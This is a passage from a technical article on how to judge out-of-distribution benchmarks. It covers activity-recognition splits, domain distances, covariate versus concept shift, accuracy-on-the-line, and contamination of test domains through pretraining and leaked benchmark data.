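| Outdoor | 76.8% | 88.6% | 11.8 |
| Water | 71.0% | 86.2% | 15.2 |
| Dim light | 72.4% | 89.3% | 16.9 |

The gap to the reference model is wider for dim light than for water, although accuracy alone would make water the largest shift. The reference model also does worst on water. Zhang and colleagues call their reference "Oracle", which is easy to confuse with the oracle selection in HAROOD. Oracle selection uses target accuracy to pick among models trained only on source data, so it doesn't estimate the accuracy achievable on the target.

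A target-trained reference needs plenty of labeled target data, which is often the thing nobody has. WILDS therefore uses several kinds of reference.

| Reference | Trained on | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target domain | Target domain | Needs enough target data to train a good model |
| Mixed-to-test | Sources plus some target data | Target domain | A little target data may close only part of the gap |
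| Train-to-train | Sources | Sources | Cannot separate shift from difficulty |

Train-to-train is ordinary in-distribution accuracy, which benchmarks already compute. It is a sound reference only if there is reason to think the target is no harder than the sources. The Norwegian study made a mixed-to-test comparison by adding other older people's recordings to the training data. Performance improved by roughly three points overall and six for people with walking aids, which gives an estimate of the drop caused by the age shift.

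Khayami and colleagues' results show how a reference can change how a low score should be interpreted. Their networks trained on students did far worse on older adults than on younger people, which alone would suggest a severe shift, but networks trained on other older adults scored slightly lower still. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not match in every detail. Taken at face value, it means that a week of ordinary life is hard to label whoever supplies the training data. The reference could also be weak, since each of those networks learned from just 12 older people.

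A reference score can also be too high. If the target-trained model sees other windows from the people it is tested on, it benefits from the same leaks as a record-wise split, and the gap to its score overstates the shift. In HAROOD's DSADS test, each target group contains two people, so a test-to-test reference without this leak would have to train on one person and test on the other, which would make it nearly useless. A mixed reference that trains on seven people and tests on the eighth would work better there.

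Another option is to score the difficulty of individual examples. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives every test image a confusion score, based on the probabilities that trained models assign to the classes. The shifted test sets contain more high-confusion images, which is a major source of the drop in accuracy. The score comes from models trained on the source data, so an image can score high either because it is blurred or because the training data contained nothing like it. The score explains where the errors fall, but it can't replace a reference model trained on the target data.

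### Distances between domains

A distance needs no trained classifier and no labels. Lu and colleagues use two standard ones to compare the scenarios in HAROOD.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to two similar windows and a low value to two different ones. It compares how alike windows are within each domain with how alike they are across domains:

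$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from domain P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. If windows from different domains resemble each other as much as windows from the same domain, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves:

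$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Each γ is a plan for moving the probability in P to match Q, and the formula uses the plan that requires the least movement. If one person's readings are 1, 2 and 3 and another's are 2, 3 and 4, every reading moves by 1, so the distance is 1.

The Wasserstein distance and MMD both depend on the scale of the data. Recording the same readings in meters per second squared instead of multiples of gravity makes the Wasserstein distance 9.8 times larger. MMD doesn't change in proportion to the scale. With the common kernel exp(−(x−y)²/2), the MMD between a person whose readings are always 0 and one whose readings are always 1 is 0.89. Dividing all readings by ten lowers it to 0.10, but multiplying them by ten raises it only to 1.41, because the kernel gives readings that far apart a similarity of almost 0.

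Lu and colleagues computed the distances on normalized raw signals because activity recognition has no standard pretrained network to supply features. They did this once with min-max scaling, which fits the data between 0 and 1, and once with standard scaling, which gives the data a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table below shows their MMD values, each with its rank among the 11 tests, and one column of earth mover's distance (EMD). Each window size is the product of the input dimensions they list.

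| Test | Numbers per window | MMD, min-max | MMD, standard | EMD, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New person, DSADS | 5,625 | 0.287 (8th) | 0.025 (9th) | 51.4 |
| New person, USC-HAD | 1,200 | 0.741 (1st) | 0.029 (5th) | 17.2 |
| New person, UCI-HAR | 768 | 0.242 (9th) | 0.026 (7th) | 15.3 |
| New person, PAMAP2 | 5,400 | 0.437 (5th) | 0.039 (4th) | 48.8 |
| New person, EMG | 1,600 | 0.177 (11th) | 0.007 (11th) | 31.4 |
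| New person, WESAD | 1,600 | 0.241 (10th) | 0.019 (10th) | 27.5 |
| New position, DSADS | 1,125 | 0.729 (2nd) | 0.027 (6th) | 26.9 |
| New dataset | 300 | 0.576 (3rd) | 0.064 (1st) | 4.0 |
| Later time, PAMAP2 | 5,400 | 0.483 (4th) | 0.026 (8th) | 21.5 |
| Later time, EMG | 1,600 | 0.316 (6th) | 0.062 (2nd) | 34.5 |
| Later time, WESAD | 1,600 | 0.314 (7th) | 0.045 (3rd) | 29.5 |

With min-max scaling, the largest discrepancy is 0.741, between groups of people in USC-HAD. With standard scaling, that test ranks fifth, the new-dataset test ranks first at 0.064, and the EMG time test moves from sixth to second. The order also reverses for the two PAMAP2 tests, which share their sensors and window length. The later-time test has the larger discrepancy of the two with min-max scaling, but the smaller one with standard scaling, where the new-person test ranks higher.

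This is probably because min-max scaling divides by the range, which a single large jolt can set, while standard scaling divides by the typical spread. A recording with a few extreme spikes therefore shrinks more under min-max scaling than a smooth one does, which changes the relative sizes of the datasets. Since neither scaling is the correct one, neither order of the datasets is correct.

EMD is even less useful for comparing scenarios. Lu and colleagues describe it as the minimum work needed to transform one distribution into another, which is also what the Wasserstein distance measures. But their values for the two differ by a factor of thousands in some rows, probably because one was calculated from single readings and the other from whole windows. EMD is largest for new people in DSADS and smallest for a new dataset, although in the 2022 experiments models given ordinary training did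 far better on the new people than on the new dataset. Windows that contain more numbers tend to be farther apart, whatever the shift. Lu and colleagues warn that the number of dimensions and classes affects the distances.

Benchmark builders could correct for part of this by computing the same distance between two random halves of one domain and reporting how far the cross-domain value exceeds it. They could also compute the distance separately for each activity, because otherwise a quarter of a recording that contains most of the running will look far from the other quarters even if everyone runs as before.

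### Covariate shift and concept shift

The distance between inputs doesn't measure changes in which labels go with those inputs. For example, a vertical, motionless sensor on the thigh means the wearer is standing, but on the chest it could mean standing or sitting. Even if the readings from both positions were identical, a model could misclassify the ones from the chest.

Zhang and colleagues measure the two kinds of change separately. They factor the joint distribution as P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X). Covariate shift is a change in P(X), which says how common each input is. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which says what label goes with an input. They define covariate shift as the largest difference between the two domains in how much any two classifiers disagree:

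$$M_{cov}=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\big|L_{tr}(h_1,h_2)-L_{te}(h_1,h_2)\big|$$

L is the average loss between two classifiers over the inputs of a domain, and H is the set of classifiers considered. If H contains every possible function and the loss is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, the formula reduces to half the total absolute difference between the two input densities. It then ranges from 0, for identical input distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap.

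The check for concept shift compares the true labeling rules of the training and test domains. It computes the share of inputs on which the rules disagree, once over the training inputs and once over the test inputs. The smaller share is M_min and the larger is M_max.

An invented example with three kinds of signal shows the arithmetic.

| Signal | Share, younger | Share, older | Label, younger | Label, older |
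|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rhythm | 20% | 50% | Climbing stairs | Walking |
| Fast rhythm | 40% | 10% | Walking | Walking |
| Stillness | 40% | 40% | Standing | Standing |

The shares differ by 30, 30 and 0 percentage points, so covariate shift is half their sum, or 0.30. The rules disagree only on slow rhythms, which make up 20% of the younger group's signals and 50% of the older group's, so M_min is 0.20 and M_max is 0.50.

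Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier's test error is at most its training error plus M_cov plus M_min, and at least M_max minus M_cov minus its training error. A classifier that is perfect on the younger group must therefore misclassify between 20% and 50% of the older group's signals. A classifier that follows the younger group's rule everywhere gets every slow rhythm wrong, so its error on the older group is 50%, the upper limit.

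The NICO++ paper concludes that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes the test difficult, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable from source data. It estimates that NICO++ has a covariate shift of 0.338 and an M_max of 0.192. PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, has 0.325 and 0.537. For PACS, the lower limit on target error would be 0.537 − 0.325, so even a model with no training errors would be wrong on at least 21% of the target.

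The concept-shift figure for PACS is hard to believe, since people label a sketch of a dog by the same rule as a photograph of one. The figure is probably high because Zhang and colleagues have no access to the true labeling rules and estimate them with models trained on the source and target domains. When a model trained on photographs mislabels sketches, its mistakes count as a different labeling rule. The estimate therefore mixes real changes in meaning with the failure to generalize that the benchmark exists to measure, so it can't show which kind of shift a split contains. The definitions are still useful because a benchmark builder can often tell, by considering the sensor, whether the same signal could have two labels.

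### Whether the target exposes shortcuts

Many methods for domain generalization aim to stop models from using spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was learning to recognize collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model would miss patients who haven't been treated yet. An activity recognizer that has learned the vibration of one lab's exercise bike has the same fault.

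A split tests robustness to a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the target data. Neither a large drop in performance nor a large distance between the source and target data guarantees this.

One sign to look for is accuracy on the line. Researchers train many models on the same sources and plot each as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the points usually fall close to a rising line, so that a model which does better at home also does better away. Formally, some slope a and small tolerance ε satisfy, for every model f,

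$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f))\big|\le\epsilon$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 84% to 97.7% covers the same distance as going from 50% to 84%. The line rises if a is positive and falls if a is negative.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations if models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy on it.

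1. Using a spurious correlation raises accuracy in-distribution, because the correlation holds there.
2. If the target breaks the correlation badly enough, using it lowers accuracy out-of-distribution.
3. Models that lean on the correlation then do better at home and worse away than models that ignore it, so the rising line disappears.
4. A benchmark that still shows a strong rising line therefore has a target in which the shortcuts do little harm.
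5. On such a benchmark ordinary training is hard to beat, since using every available correlation is a good strategy there. A method that removes shortcuts has nothing to gain, and its score says little about whether it removes them.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) describes in words how much the target must break the correlation. The non-causal correlations must reverse out-of-distribution, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

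A toy calculation, separate from their proof, shows what "far enough" can mean. Let y be +1 for cycling and −1 for anything else. The model receives a leg-movement signal, y plus noise, and a bike-vibration signal, m·y plus noise. Both noises have a standard deviation of 1, and m is 1 in the lab. A model that uses only leg movement is right with probability Φ(1), or 84%, whatever the value of m. A model that adds the two signals is right with probability Φ((1+m)/√2).

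| Strength of the vibration cue in the target (m) | Leg movement only | Both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the lab) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 80% |
| 0 (no information) | 84% | 76% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84% | 50% |

The model that uses the shortcut does worse than the one that doesn't only once m falls below √2 − 1, about 0.41. At m = 0.6, the correlation has clearly weakened, so a shift has occurred, but the model that uses the shortcut still does better. A benchmark with that target would rank a shortcut-free method second.

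Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading out-of-distribution datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still display accuracy on the line. By their criterion, most are misspecified and only a few are suitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. To build better datasets, they recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change correlations in the data without anyone designing the change. In activity recognition, a small example would be a hospital replacing all its exercise bikes halfway through a study.

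Colored MNIST, the usual artificial case, colors handwritten digits red or green so that color predicts the label in training. *OoD Bench* (2022) uses it to illustrate correlation shift, which it separates from the diversity shift that dominates most datasets. The training domains matter as much as the target. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), ordinary methods did badly on a target where the color rule was reversed. Adding a second domain with a reversed rule, so that the training data contained one too, brought the worst score much closer to the typical one. The amount of training data also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares a model trained normally on colored digits with one that sees only gray digits. With 500 training images, they scored 69% and 82% on the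 target. With 2,000, they scored 90% and 93%.

Step 3 most needs checking, because it assumes that the models on the plot differ in how much they use the shortcut. If they all use it equally, the points can still form a rising line, with every model doing badly on the target and the generally better ones doing slightly less badly. So unless the models are varied, a rising line is weaker evidence of a harmless shift than the argument implies.

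Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, give evidence that collections of models often aren't varied enough. They used Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset that tests tumor detection on tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. They took ten networks pretrained from different random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each set to rely on different features.

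For nearly every pretrained network, accuracy on the new hospital fell as training went on, while accuracy on the old ones rose slowly. The trade-off was obvious among the varied classifiers, whose accuracy on both rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the old hospitals came with losses on the new one. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten pretrained networks together, keeping only the models trained for ten passes, the downward trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in an earlier large study. They also found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets.

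Their paper also lists the other shapes such a plot can take, and what each suggests.

| Pattern on the plot | What Teney and colleagues infer |
|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift |
| Vertical line | Models equal at home differ away, because the training data leave several solutions open |
| Flat line at low accuracy | A shift too severe for any model to transfer |
| No clear trend | Several solutions remain open and the task is hard to learn |
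| Falling line | The patterns that help at home mislead away |

A split isn't necessarily good just because out-of-distribution accuracy fails to rise with in-distribution accuracy across models. This can happen because the target exposes shortcuts or because it is too hard for any of the models. A reference model trained on the target data helps distinguish the two cases. If it also does badly, the target is probably just hard.

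### Reversals inside the average

Target accuracy can also rise with source accuracy overall while falling for most of the target. In an invented example, the target has 100 windows, 60 from people who shuffle and 40 from people who walk briskly. Recognizer A classifies 45 of the 60 and 15 of the 40 correctly. Recognizer B, which is more accurate on source data, classifies 42 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 correctly. B is more accurate overall, 72% to 60%, but less accurate for the people who shuffle, 70% to 75%.

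Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for such subsets. For each dataset they trained hundreds or thousands of models, up to 4,200, and recorded which target examples each one got right. They then used an optimizer to search for a subset of a given size on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had the lowest correlation. They found the subset with some of the models and measured the correlation with others, so that the result would not be specific to the models used in the search.

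The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was below −0.3.

| Dataset | Task | Full target | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumor or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
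| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumor or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | Ten kinds of animal | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images, which make up three quarters of the set. On those images, models that did better on the usual score tended to do worse.

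An optimizer that searches for a reversal will tend to find one, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. Subsets of the target images farthest from the training images, measured in the feature space of a pretrained network, usually had positive correlations too. This counts against using distance as a check, since the examples farthest from the training data were not the ones where shortcuts failed.

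Wrong labels may explain some small subsets, and these controls may not rule that out. If some target images are mislabeled, a better model will disagree with those labels more often than a worse one, so its accuracy on them will be lower. This could account for 250 images in PACS, but not plausibly for 77% of the chest X-rays. The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in recognizable ways. For example, the rate of "Pleural Other", a category of conditions in the lining of the lung, was 68% among them and 61% in the full set. For the everyday photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

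### When a mild shift is the realistic one

Mania and Sra, whose explanation Teney and colleagues discuss, attribute rising lines to benchmarks that contain only mild shifts. A product builder can reasonably answer that their products face mild shifts. A hospital that straps the same sensor to every patient's lower back has no use for a test in which the sensor's readings reverse their meaning. For that hospital, a benchmark with a rising line predicts performance in deployment well, and following the advice to replace it with a harsher one would make the scores less representative of actual use. Wenzel and colleagues go further and hold that a correlation across the whole target isn't spurious at all, a view that Salaudeen and colleagues cite as opposed to their own.

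Salaudeen and colleagues reply that correlations reflecting historical bias, such as the one between occupation and gender, are common everywhere. A benchmark gathered from the real world will have them in both its training and test data, so a model that relies on them will score well while making errors on the people who don't fit them. Likewise, if chest tubes are as common in the new hospital as in the old one, average accuracy will hold up, but the errors will fall on untreated patients, whom the software is meant to help.

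Both sides can be right because they use the score for different purposes. If the score is meant to predict average accuracy for a known kind of deployment, the split should contain the shift that deployment brings, however mild. Testing whether a method resists shortcuts requires a target in which some shortcut fails, and a builder who claims such resistance should be able to name that shortcut. None of HAROOD's four scenarios is named after a shortcut. Testing on a new volunteer, for example, may leave a shortcut intact if that person rides the same exercise bike in the same lab.

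Checking HAROOD's splits would require no further training. For every target, its protocol already trains 60 networks per method with a single architecture, or 960 across the 16 methods, and each network's accuracy on the sources and on the target can be plotted. Teney and colleagues' results suggest distinguishing the stages of training on the plot, and the OODSelect results suggest drawing it for each person or activity as well as for the whole target. Source accuracy should be measured on people held out of training, so that it doesn't include memorized windows.

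## Pretrained models and the meaning of "unseen"

A model can already have been trained on a target domain that is held out of the benchmark's training data. Image classifiers usually start from weights pretrained on a large general dataset, which may contain the target domain. If that dataset included sketches, a test that holds out sketches no longer shows how the model performs on a new style, even though none of the benchmark's own sketches were used for training.

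The same can happen with wearables. Suppose a company downloads a network pretrained on wrist and ankle recordings from a thousand people, trains it further on its own wrist data and tests it on ankle data. A good score could come from the company's training method or from the ankle recordings in the pretraining data, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

HAROOD largely avoids the problem by leaving out pretraining, though Napoli and Borin count this among its gaps. The problem remains in computer vision, where DomainBed starts from ResNet-50, an image network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, trace the use of ImageNet weights to the first baseline released with PACS. Later researchers kept using them so that their results would be comparable. But several standard target domains,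 such as the photographs in PACS, look much like ImageNet.

### How much the pretrained weights contribute

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the source domains in two ways: fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer, and linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning makes more use of the source domains, and in ordinary image classification it is normally more accurate if there is enough data. The table gives average accuracy on the target domains.

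| Dataset | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| VLCS | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| NICO++ | 74.1% | 76.1% |
| DomainNet | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| PACS | 67.3% | 85.3% |

On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, the network did better when only its last layer was trained on the source domains. On the other four datasets, fine-tuning had the higher average score, by 18 points on PACS. The difference between the two methods depended on the style of the target domain. When the PACS target was photographs, last-layer training scored 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%, but when it was sketches they scored 45.9% and 77.1%. On DomainNet, last-layer training scored higher on real photographs and lower on the other five styles.

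Next, Yu and colleagues froze the first one, two or three of the network's four blocks. On four target domains, three of them photographs, accuracy rose as they froze more. They also measured each domain's distance from ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two image collections. OfficeHome's real photographs were the closest, at 57, and last-layer training did 5% better on them in relative terms. PACS sketches were the farthest, at 210, and it did 40% worse. Across the seven domains with both figures, last-layer training did relatively worse the farther the domain was from ImageNet, with few exceptions.

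Finally, Yu and colleagues changed the pretraining. Two other networks pretrained with labels, one smaller and one more modern, still did better on OfficeHome with last-layer training than with fine-tuning. But ResNet-50 with weights from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels, scored 43.4% with last-layer training and 57.3% with fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that labelled pretraining leaks information about the target, and they recommend self-supervised weights or training from scratch.

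The last step is weaker evidence than the others, because fine-tuning also beats last-layer training when the pretrained features are poor. Weights from another self-supervised method, SimCLR-v2, gave 7.5% with last-layer training and 53.8% with fine-tuning, which is little evidence for or against leakage. Self-supervised models are also trained on the pretraining images, so photographs are no more "unseen" to them than to models pretrained with labels. However, they don't learn the link between images and category names.

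Fine-tuning may have lost on OfficeHome for another reason. Kumar and colleagues, whom Yu and colleagues cite, showed that it can distort good pretrained features when the shift is large. But distortion only does harm if the features already worked on the target, so the accuracy still comes mostly from pretraining.

### What happened to the rankings

If pretraining helped every method equally, it would raise all the scores without changing the ranking. To test this, Yu and colleagues compared a leaderboard of ten methods that started from supervised ImageNet weights with new leaderboards that used two sets of self-supervised weights. They also trained the methods from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the only two datasets large enough. The first three columns of the table rank the methods by their average over five datasets. The last column ranks them by their mean over DomainNet and NICO++,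 which reproduces the published correlations exactly.

| Method | Labelled ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, vision transformer | From scratch, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Mixup | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GroupDRO | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
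| IRM | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| MMD | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

RSC, which pushes the network to use features that are harder to learn, rose from seventh to second with both sets of self-supervised weights. Fishr and SagNet, which look for what stays the same across domains, beat ERM on the old leaderboard but not on either new one. The ranking with weights pretrained with labels had a rank correlation of only 0.261 with the ranking from scratch, compared with 0.576 for MoCo-v2 and 0.600 for MoCo-v3. Yu and colleagues therefore treat self-supervised weights as the better substitute for training from scratch.

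These correlations are computed over ten methods. Two unrelated rankings of ten items have a correlation of at least 0.65 in absolute value about one time in twenty, so the difference between 0.26 and 0.6 is suggestive at most. Small errors in the scores can also change the correlations. The MoCo-v2 leaderboard lists SagNet at 59.2% on OfficeHome, but its four domain scores average 61.2%. Using 61.2% would move SagNet from ninth to seventh and lower the correlation to 0.50.

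The old and new leaderboards also differ in more than the weights. Yu and colleagues took most of the old scores from published results. For the new leaderboards they tried 10 settings per method instead of 20, trained for longer on DomainNet, and tested on two target domains at once on the larger datasets to limit leakage through oracle selection. They gave MMD a new search range because its training had been failing, which may fully explain its rise from tenth to fifth. Only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh in the MoCo-v3 scores.

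Some of the results still look solid. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, ranked first on all three pretrained leaderboards. Yu and colleagues say it also ranked first when networks were trained from scratch. It did on DomainNet, but Mixup beat it on NICO++ by 58.8% to 55.3%. CORAL's results raise a concern about the proposed remedy. It ranked second with labelled weights, third with both kinds of self-supervised weights and ninth from scratch, so its high rank seems to depend on having pretrained features of some kind.

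### Test sets that the pretrained model finds unfamiliar

Newer methods start from much stronger weights than ImageNet's. The usual choice is CLIP, which learns from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions to give an image and a matching text similar embeddings, or lists of numbers. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, kept CLIP and changed the test data instead. For each target image I, they computed how well the untouched model connects it to a text T that names its correct class, such as "A photo of a dog":

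$$\mathrm{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

Here f_I and f_T turn the image and the text into embeddings, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on the source domains much better than the presence of a similar-looking image in the pretraining data did. Accuracy was close to zero on the images with the lowest scores.

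Teterwak and colleagues then divided five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because they often contained the class name as written text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy starts to climb, a threshold they concede is somewhat subjective. They trained every method on the full source data and tested it on each part separately.

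| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Ceiling (target data included in training) | 91.0% | 75.8% |

ERM did worse than the untouched model on both parts, so ordinary fine-tuning removed more useful knowledge than it added. CLIPood and the older methods MIRO and MPA, which were used together, all work partly by keeping the network close to its pretrained state or by averaging weights. CLIPood does better than MIRO with MPA on the well-aligned images, but they perform equally well on the others.

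The ceiling falls by 15 points between the columns, so about half of CLIPood's 28-point drop comes from images that are harder for any model. Much of the rest comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs, where CLIPood scores 19.9% on the poorly aligned images against a ceiling of 83.2%. Without that dataset, the average gap to the ceiling on poorly aligned images shrinks from 18.7 points to 7.6.

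Teterwak and colleagues call the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". These names are too strong, because the score measures how well CLIP learned an image's label, and Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why. For example, an image labelled "car" may score low because the car is small and in front of a historic building, even though CLIP has seen millions of images in that style. The split also depends on the particular network, so a benchmark that adopts it has to recompute it for every new set of weights.

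### Training sets filtered by style

The other remedy is to remove the target domain from the pretraining data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images of the same kind, such as different sketches.

Copies of benchmark test images are common in pretraining data. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the test images of popular benchmarks. They found identical or nearly identical versions of 4.64% of ImageNet's test images and 10.67% of OpenImages'. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.65% of the ImageNet validation images that had such a copy in LAION and 53.54% of those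 that didn't. But 2,281 of the 50,000 validation images had a copy, so leaving them out lowered overall accuracy by only 0.64 percentage points.

Removing near-copies of test images from the training data does not necessarily remove the test domain. In earlier work, Mayilvahanan and other researchers deleted LAION images that closely resembled benchmark test images, and CLIP trained on the rest still did well on sketches and paintings. This was weak evidence that CLIP can handle unseen domains, because the later study found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection, over 11 million images, were still "renditions", meaning drawings, paintings and similar pictures.

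So they built a filter for image style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, added labelled images from the test sets, and trained classifiers on them. They kept only images classified as natural with very high confidence, which left 57 million out of 200 million. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested it on benchmarks they had cleaned with the same filter.

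| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

When its training data contained no renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on this filtered data had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample, and this ratio barely changed as the training data grew from 4 million to 57 million images. A larger training set alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap, though web collections are now far larger than 57 million images.

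When the filter called an image natural, it was right 98% of the time on validation images and 95% on test images, so one to three million of the 57 million may be something else. Accuracy without any renditions could therefore be lower than 17.81%. The approach also needs a domain that people can recognize and label. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect difficulty with less obvious shifts, and a classifier for "recorded by someone over 70" would be much harder to build than one for drawings.

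### Models whose training data nobody outside can inspect

Filtering requires access to the training data, and developers of large language models usually keep theirs secret. Some researchers have nevertheless used these models to recognize activities by pasting sensor readings into the prompt. Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024) tested GPT-4 this way on two public datasets and reported that it could recognize activities without any training examples.

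In *Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets!*, Haresamudram, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 had already seen public sensor data. They gave it ten consecutive rows from a public sensor file and asked for the next row word for word. They repeated this 25 times per file and measured how closely each answer matched the real row, where 1 means identical.

| Dataset | Match | What GPT-4 got right |
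|---|---|---|
| Capture-24 | 0.94 | Rows that often repeat the one before |
| HHAR | 0.86 | Mostly timestamps, labels and device names |
| Daphnet | 0.81 | Many sensor readings, digit for digit |
| MHEALTH | 0.78 | Mainly gyroscope columns that repeat for several rows |
| PAMAP2 | 0.74 | Mostly timestamps and labels |

A high match alone doesn't show that GPT-4 memorized a dataset. Capture-24 has the highest match, but a program that copied the previous row would also do well on it. Only Daphnet, a set of recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, gives real evidence of memorization, and only for some participants. Running the same test on recordings that have never been public would show how well GPT-4 can score by guessing.

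Ji and colleagues used Capture-24 and HHAR, for which the evidence of memorization is inconclusive. Nobody has shown that their result came from memorized data, but nobody can rule it out, because a model may have trained on data that it doesn't reproduce. The evidence for PAMAP2 is also inconclusive, which matters more here because HAROOD uses that dataset and includes a language-model baseline. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest testing on data that isn't openly downloadable, such as MobiAct, which researchers get by filling in a form.

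By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence of leaked tests in other fields. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers at Xinxu AI and the group GAIR examined four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, its answer options and the reference answer all matched.

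ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the original's misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. The researchers then recalculated the average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

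| Base model | Original average | Leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
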